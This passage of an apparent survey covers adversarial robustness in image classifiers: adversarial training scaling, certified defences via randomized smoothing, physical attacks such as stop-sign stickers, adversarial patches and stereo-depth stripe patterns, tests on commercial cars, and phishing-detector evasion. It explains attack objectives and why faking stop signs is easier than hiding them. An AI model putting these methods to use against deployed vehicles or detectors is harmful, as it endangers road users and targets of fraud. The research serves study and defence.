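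According to the fitted law, the 2023 network was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images but with the same total computation, and reached 71.59%. They trained their best network on 500 million examples and reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) improve a trained network with little computation. They freeze its weights and measure the mean and standard deviation of each channel (the output of one of the network's filters). In use, the network replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean and leaves all other values unchanged. They argue that small variations around the mean contribute little to ordinary classification, but that an attacker can exploit them. Their first version raised the 71.07%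 network to 72.08% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.03 points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a later version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. That version applies the same technique to the network design that Bartoldson and colleagues had used.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87% | 44.04% |
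| Best network design of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, later version, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The last gain is less certain than the others. Replacing nearby values with their mean creates a zero slope, much as rounding did in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. One of AutoAttack's four attacks does not use gradients, which gives some protection against a false result, but an attack that uses a smooth approximation of this step might erase part of the 1.6-point gain. Progress has also slowed. When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

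### A possible ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic synthetic images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the projection extends the fitted curve by about nine orders of magnitude.

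They then asked why the curve should stop short of 100%. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, labelled the altered versions of these images. The team assumed that people would correctly label every image the network got right, which put average human accuracy on the full set at 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling.

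Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because, after the attack, they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. An altered horse, for example, might look like something else to people too. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features that people cannot see. The attacker then has to change features that people do use, and on a picture only 32 pixels wide, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do so.

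Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without those images, so they do more to explain why people score below 100% than why the network scores below people. The human average is weak evidence because it comes from three people who worked on the project.

Ordinary training on a huge number of images is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blurring and noise, and artistic versions of the same subject. On average, the attack success rate followed this line:

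attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers it only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by 13.4 points, but the larger models had generally been trained on more images too, so these two figures partly measure the same thing.

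Data quality also mattered. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not beat it. None of these attacks used gradients to find the worst change for a particular model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models resist small, carefully computed perturbations.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

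Designers usually report the clean accuracy of a robust model without saying how well an ordinary model would have done. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives averages, with the losses in percentage points:

| Test and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against the best ordinary model |
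|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, so it has fewer training images per class and more classes to confuse. Comparison with a similar design better measures the loss from adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs and, in some cases, far more data. For 94 of the models, Bunzel could not find an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. Counting only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 loss from 17.47 points to 13.96 and the CIFAR-10 losses by much less.

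A company choosing a model would probably compare the best ordinary model with the most robust one. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracies are 99.5% and 93.6%, so with no attacker present the robust model makes 64 mistakes in every 1,000 images instead of 5. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has 91.0% clean accuracy and the most robust one has 78.80%. The latter has 62.12% robust accuracy, at half the attack budget used on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks also tend to reveal more about their training records.

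Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is avoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is inherent, while others have argued that a better definition of robustness or better training could reconcile them. There is some reason for optimism about the size of the loss, since the average clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has the smallest loss against the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points.

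### A proof from random noise

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack measures only how often a model withstands four particular attacks. A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Early methods worked only on small networks, because they had to track every possible change to the input through every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest guarantee the method allows and applied it to ImageNet.

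The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network, usually trained on noisy images, classifies each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

Suppose that the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

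R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = (0.25/2) × (2.33 + 2.33), which is about 0.58.

The proof assumes the worst network that could have produced these votes. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues showed that this does the most damage if the network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. With 99% of the copies on the correct side, that surface lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. Moving the image 0.25, or one standard deviation, towards the surface reduces the distance to 1.33 standard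 deviations, and the correct answer still gets 91% of the votes. After a move of 0.5 it gets 63%, and at 0.58 the vote is tied. A real network's boundary may be less favourable to the attacker, in which case the classifier withstands larger changes than the certificate guarantees.

A certified radius of 0.58 is small for a large image. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2, which is 21 times the radius. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image would shift each colour value by less than half the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. If the same change were concentrated in a single colour value, it could shift that value by 148 steps out of 255.

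More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | Radius | Images classified correctly and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The computer has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning category and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. The chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method cannot certify a radius much above 3.8σ, or about 0.95 when σ is 0.25, because a finite sample cannot prove that p_A is 1.

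Returning an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing an image towards a tied vote so that the classifier gives no answer, which may be all the attacker wants.

Later work has made certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the network and reports certifying images nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids random sampling by building a network whose output can never change by more than the length of the change to its input. If such a network chooses between two classes by whether its score is above zero, and an input scores 0.8, no change shorter than 0.8 can reverse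 the answer.

The limits for successive layers multiply. If each of ten layers can double the size of a change, the overall limit is 1,024, and a score of 0.8 certifies almost nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore use layers that rotate or rearrange their inputs without stretching them, so the overall limit stays at 1. They trained networks of this type with one to two billion weights and improved on earlier ones by up to 8 percentage points on ImageNet at a radius of 1. These certificates hold with certainty, unlike those from randomized smoothing.

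### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certificates do not yet protect deployed systems. A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same for every nearby image, but not that the answer is right. In a laboratory, researchers know the true label and count only correct answers. In deployment, the true label is unknown, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a useless classifier that returns the same category for every input, with the same 75% share of the votes, and so certifies every answer.

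Such attacks do have a geometric limit. Suppose the original photograph has a certified radius of 0.58 for "stop sign", and the altered one has a certified radius of 0.3 for "speed limit". The two certified regions cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two different answers. The attacker must therefore have moved the photograph by at least 0.58 + 0.3 = 0.88. Rejecting images with small certificates forces attackers to make larger changes, but helps little when the original image had a small certificate or none. In the ImageNet test at a radius of 0.5, the classifier failed to give a correct, certified answer for about half of the images.

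Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker. A published radius shows where there are no adversarial examples, so the attacker can skip that region and start searching outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

Their broadest concern is that the word "guaranteed" may lead a company to drop its other precautions. The guarantee applies only to the stated norm and radius, and many certified radii are still too small to cover all the changes that people would not notice. The software that produces the proofs can also be faulty. *Auto-ART* cites a test suite, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

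The argument for certificates is that other defences have a record of being broken, including the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, no attack within that radius, including ones not yet invented, can push its accuracy below 49%, apart from a small statistical error. Users can therefore rely on certified accuracy in a way that they cannot rely on accuracy measured against existing attacks, which a better attack could lower.

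Certificates may also understate the protection. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a system for detecting network intrusions. In every test, the system withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one data set. Some of that gap arises because the attack tests left out inputs that the system already got wrong. The attacks were also developed on a different model, and direct ones might have succeeded more often.

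Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without providing complete protection. They object mainly to how researchers present certificates and how others may use them, not to the mathematics. On present evidence, a certificate is worth having as one safeguard among several where an attacker really can make only small changes, but it is weak evidence that any particular image is genuine.

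### Outside the budget

Adversarial training fails when the attacker makes larger changes than those used in training. The digit-recognition network of Mądry and colleagues remained largely accurate against changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply just above that limit. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) likewise reports that raising ε, the limit on the size of the change, can reduce the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to almost zero, with or without the extra defence it proposes. Some failure is inevitable because a large enough change destroys the image.

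Changing the norm is a more serious problem, because the altered picture can remain easy to recognise. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On ImageNet, its budgets are 20, 50 and 100 pixels out of 50,176. Changing 50 pixels as far as possible gives a Euclidean length of up to 12.2, the same as shifting every colour value in the image by 8/255. But it far exceeds the maximum-norm limit, so a network trained under that limit has seen nothing like it in training.

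The norm matters just as much for certificates. Cullen and colleagues give a conversion rule in which a Euclidean radius of R, for an image with d colour values, guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d. For a large photograph, this means dividing R by 388. Rotating an image or shifting it sideways can change almost every colour value by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes rarely covers either.

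MultiRobustBench, a public ranking of CIFAR-10 defences, tests for this directly. It uses nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including changes under three norms, elastic warping, recolouring and changes to the compressed data in a JPEG file. Average robustness across these attacks is a poor measure of security when the attacker can choose which one to use. *Auto-ART* recounts that in the original test of 16 models, robust accuracy under the worst choice of attack was below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. In its own tests of leading models, *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

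Training on several kinds of change widens the protection, but networks do not always generalise as people would. Zimmerli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The training worked for masks with new shapes but not for masks with new colours. Six people correctly identified more than 93% of the photographs they saw under one of the most effective masks, even at the highest opacity tested.

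## Stickers, road signs and vehicles, 2016–2026

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign can make much larger changes than the usual budgets allow, but cannot control the image a passing camera records. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that some adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute that followed. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks rarely survived realistic changes in the camera's view, and two other groups soon replied with attacks that did.

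### What a printed attack has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties of attacking a real road sign. A car's distance and angle from the sign keep changing as it approaches, and the light and weather vary. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees behind it, whereas most digital attacks alter the whole picture. A camera may not pick up very faint changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour accurately.

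Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built these variations into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, later helped to break randomised defences, but they devised it for physical objects. It looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original object, and each t is one way it might appear to the camera, such as from the left in dim light. The first term rewards changes that make the classifier give the target label, and the second penalises visible differences. λ sets the balance between them.

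Suppose one change to a sign raises the target label's score by 3 when seen from straight ahead but lowers it by 2 from the side, while another raises it by 1 from both positions. An attack computed on a single photograph from the front would use the first change. The first change raises the average score over the two views by only 0.5, while the second raises it by 1, so the new method uses the second.

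For solid objects, a 3D renderer, software that can draw the object from any position, produces the views. For a fixed position and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute how each surface colour affects the classifier's answer.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a full-colour turtle designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and classified it correctly twice. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

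An attack generally needs a larger change to work under a wider range of conditions. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible, and their designers often try to make them look innocent.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues disguised their attack as graffiti. They looked for a sticker pattern δ that minimised

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), target)

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The photographs xᵢ show the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match each one. Some photographs were real and others had computer-generated changes, because simulated conditions alone might miss some physical effects. L is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants.

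The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If the colour matches one of them exactly, that distance is zero, so the product is also zero.

To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed an attack over the whole sign, using a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and recomputed the pattern.

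They attacked two classifiers that they had built from standard designs. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other had learned from German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. The attacks were meant to turn a stop sign into a speed limit of 45 for the first classifier and 80 for the second:

| Attack | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
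|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The fixed positions were 5 to 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the driving test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, began filming about 250 feet away and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame.

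Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, the first classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a 39% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 30% probability of being a stop sign. The attack using written graffiti failed only at 10 feet or closer.

The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers succeeded 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A car has to find the sign for itself, usually with an object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a whole scene. Sceptics responded in October 2017 with a paper titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack could fool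 a detector without any cropping.

### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that an attack should suit a particular object. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that misleads a model when it appears in the camera's view. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

average over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

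The operation A rotates or resizes the patch according to t, then pastes it into a scene x at location l. Because the average covers many scenes, the finished patch does not depend on any one of them. Anyone could download and print such a patch without knowing how it works.

In the best-known demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch beside the banana, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. They suggested that this works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. Pasting a picture of a real toaster into test images in the same way worked much less well.

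The patch also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed to fool, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to label the patch itself as a toaster and still recognise everything else. Attacks on road-sign detectors therefore need to hide a real sign or make the detector report one that is not there.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

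Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four vehicle models with commercial sign-recognition systems. UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the work as a doctoral student, called the study the first large-scale evaluation of these systems in top-selling consumer brands. The tested systems represented at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023.

The team used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public object detectors and relied on the patterns also working against the cars. They ran the tests outdoors on sunny afternoons and measured the light to keep conditions consistent.

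Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than they had against academic models in earlier papers, and success on one vehicle model or type of sign did not reliably carry over to others. But at least one commercial sign-recognition function failed every time. The team listed five vehicle models, including one they had not tested, to avoid revealing exactly which cars were involved.

The average was low partly because the systems differed, and an attack that always worked on one did not work reliably on the rest. The average is therefore irrelevant to an attacker who knows which model is vulnerable.

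### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap between the published results and their own to a design they found to be common in commercial systems. These systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car no longer needs to act on it, for example when it has driven past. A single correct reading is enough to store the sign, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must succeed at every moment of the car's approach.

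Suppose a car checks for signs 20 times on the way to a junction, and each check is independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each check has a 0.9²⁰ chance of hiding it throughout, or about 12%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the chance of success is 10% at each check, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

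Consecutive frames from a car's camera look much alike, so the checks are not independent. If all 20 checks always gave the same result, the chance of success would be 90% for hiding the sign and 10% for faking one. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent checks. The team's own analysis found that the gap in success rates between the two kinds of attack could be 93.8 percentage points or more.

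The memory also changes what the earlier driving test implies. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames. With 20 independent frames and a success rate of 84.8% on each, the attack would win that vote more than 99.9% of the time. If one correct reading is enough to defeat the attack, and every frame on which the attack fails gives a correct reading, the attacker's chance falls to about 4%.

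Wang told UC Irvine that the memory feature made it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. Adding memory to guard against missed signs may therefore make fake signs more dangerous.

### Controllers that overrule the model

Steering also depends on more than the vision model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, had all been entered in a public competition. The attacker knew the weights of each program's vision model but could not alter the program's other parts.

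The first set of patches was designed to make the car stop on a straight road, and it worked against all three programs. The patches needed the right colours to work. Against TCP, a patch computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had no effect, while one that allowed for it stopped the car in all three trials.

The second set tried to steer the car into the opposite lane or make it miss a turn. The patches did mislead the vision models in TCP and NEAT, but both cars stayed on course. These models predict a series of points for the car to follow, and other software turns the points into steering commands in two stages:

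1. A rule compares the predicted path with the next point on the car's GPS route. If they differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point instead.
2. A PID controller sets the steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. This can smooth out a brief false prediction.

When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, probably because of its controller. TCP's GPS rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

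The GPS route shows where the road goes but not whether something is blocking it, which may be why the rules stopped the false turns but not the false stops. Ordinary control software can therefore block an attack on the model, but Wong and colleagues did not design their patches to get round the rules, so the results don't show that the software would withstand an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew how far the predicted path could stray before the rule took over might aim for a smaller error within that limit.

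Simpler vehicles may have no such protection. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small robot cars that steered by a single camera, and the cars turned sharply off course. They also cite an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

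### Stripes that distort distance

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a distance called the disparity. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones:

distance = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity. To find d, the software slides a small piece of one image across the other until the two match.

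A repeated pattern can match in several places. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, if the pattern repeats every s pixels, disparities of d, d + s, d + 2s and so on all fit about equally well. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the car ahead is 10 metres away. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. If stripes on the car repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 will also match, and the software may place the car at 15 or 7.5 metres.

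The University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) that a team led by Sara Rampazzi had found this weakness in a range of sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it calculated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

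Rampazzi pointed out that this can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same kind of pattern. To defend against it, the team added software to conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. The announcement gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

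A patch with a simple repeated pattern can fail to fool a depth model. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a model estimated that such a patch was 7.1 metres away when it was really 7 metres away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated pieces made printed patches much more effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reported a similar result using a different method. Its search tended to select sharp, repeated blocks with many hollow spaces, and the researchers tested such patches with cameras on a real ground vehicle. The vehicle had no laser sensor to measure the true distance, so they estimated it from the images.

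A false distance estimate can also hide an obstacle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes textures that cover an object's whole surface. In simulation, a human figure covered in one of them blended into the background of the depth map, where a driving system might fail to notice it.

An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the scene. Earlier work put specially designed stickers or extra optics on the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied physical imperfections, such as scratches on the lens, that can distort estimated distances.

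Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and these sensors could contradict a false camera reading. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and warned that attackers can also target the software that reconciles the sensors. In a simulation, they coordinated false infrared and lidar signals to make a nonexistent object appear. An attacker would need far more equipment for this than for a sticker. The review found that few studies had examined attacks on combined sensors or tested them in realistic conditions.

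### Are road attacks overstated?

The argument that these attacks are overstated is that fooling a model does not always change what a vehicle does. The most famous result came from a classifier that the researchers had built themselves and fed hand-cropped images of signs. Published attacks worked much less often on commercial cars. In simulation, GPS rules and controllers kept two cars on course after patches had fooled their models. An attacker can also cover or remove a stop sign, which works against both human and automated drivers.

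Alfred Chen, who worked with Wang on the commercial tests, argues that rare failures matter because so many vehicles are exposed to them. In March 2025, Chen noted that Waymo was providing more than 150,000 driverless rides a week and that millions of Teslas with Autopilot were on the road. A printed sign also stays in place and can affect every car that passes. If 5,000 cars a day pass a false stop sign and 2% of them are a model that always stops for it, the sign will stop 100 cars a day.

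The evidence supports the sceptics on hidden signs and hijacked steering, at least for attacks that ignore the rest of the vehicle. The evidence on unnecessary braking is less reassuring. A car's memory makes false stop signs easier to plant, the stopping patches worked on all three simulated driving programs, and the projected pattern in Florida made a vehicle ahead seem too close. Rampazzi warned that an unexpected hard brake could endanger the vehicles behind. Manufacturers can test for this, but they would have to test each model separately, because the commercial results show that one car's resistance is a poor guide to another's.

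## What real attackers do to deployed classifiers, 2018–2026

Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this example to argue that most research on defences had little to do with real security problems. In the standard research set-up, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example.

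### Attackers who can make visible changes

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| People must not be able to see any change | No convincing example |
| The content of a particular item must survive | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| The input must not look suspicious | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
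| The input must deliver a message or a working program | Spam and malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attacker who can't make an invisible change to an input will use a visible one, though an invisible change might go unnoticed for longer. People who pirate a boxing match have to get past software that scans for copyrighted video, but their viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or one filmed from a television screen. Spammers who hide text in images compose the whole image themselves, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

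Researchers who test against small changes can reply that this is a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against an attacker who can make large ones. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and notes that progress has been slow even on that.

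This justifies further study of small perturbations, but it is a weak reason to choose a model for its robustness to them. Adversarially trained networks can lose most of their accuracy when perturbations fall just outside the limit used in training, so robustness within that limit gives little assurance about the visible changes that attackers make. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

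### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector.

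Phishing pages imitate well-known websites to steal passwords or money. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial phishing detector that scores how closely a page resembles the genuine sites of well-known brands. The detector treats a page with a high score as phishing unless it is one of those sites. If the score is low, it assumes the page is unrelated and lets it through. Pages with scores in between go to human analysts.

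In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others by hand, and they have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces case records from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases and blurred its logo in 23. Others had cropped the logo. These tricks take little effort, and phishers have known about them for decades.

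The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, but their sample was unlikely to include the most successful attacks. A phisher with a good gradient attack would try to push the page's score well below the uncertain range, so that the detector would let the page through without an analyst seeing it. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had recommended aiming for this kind of confident mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers might be computing gradients, though no one could yet prove it.

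*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. It analysed messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, but only those that recipients had recognised and reported.

More recent work has not reported a confirmed case either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It notes that attackers cannot normally see the detector's gradients and that these systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries.

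A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues took phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and showed them to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most of the participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others. A company could therefore reduce harm more by prioritising the convincing pages its detector misses than by treating every missed page as equally serious.

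### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, and that researchers measure this effort badly. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries makes the winner's attack look like less work, but a criminal might prefer the one that was ready sooner.

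Research papers rarely consider how much money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured the attacker's time.

The system around a model can also make attacks harder. Spammers had to get past all four layers of Facebook's spam detector. The early layers blocked large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few messages reached. The system did not respond immediately, so spammers could not easily tell what had given them away.

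AI agents may make attacks faster, but the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 had the defence's code, which a phisher attacking a company's private system usually wouldn't have.

### Malware and email filters in 2019

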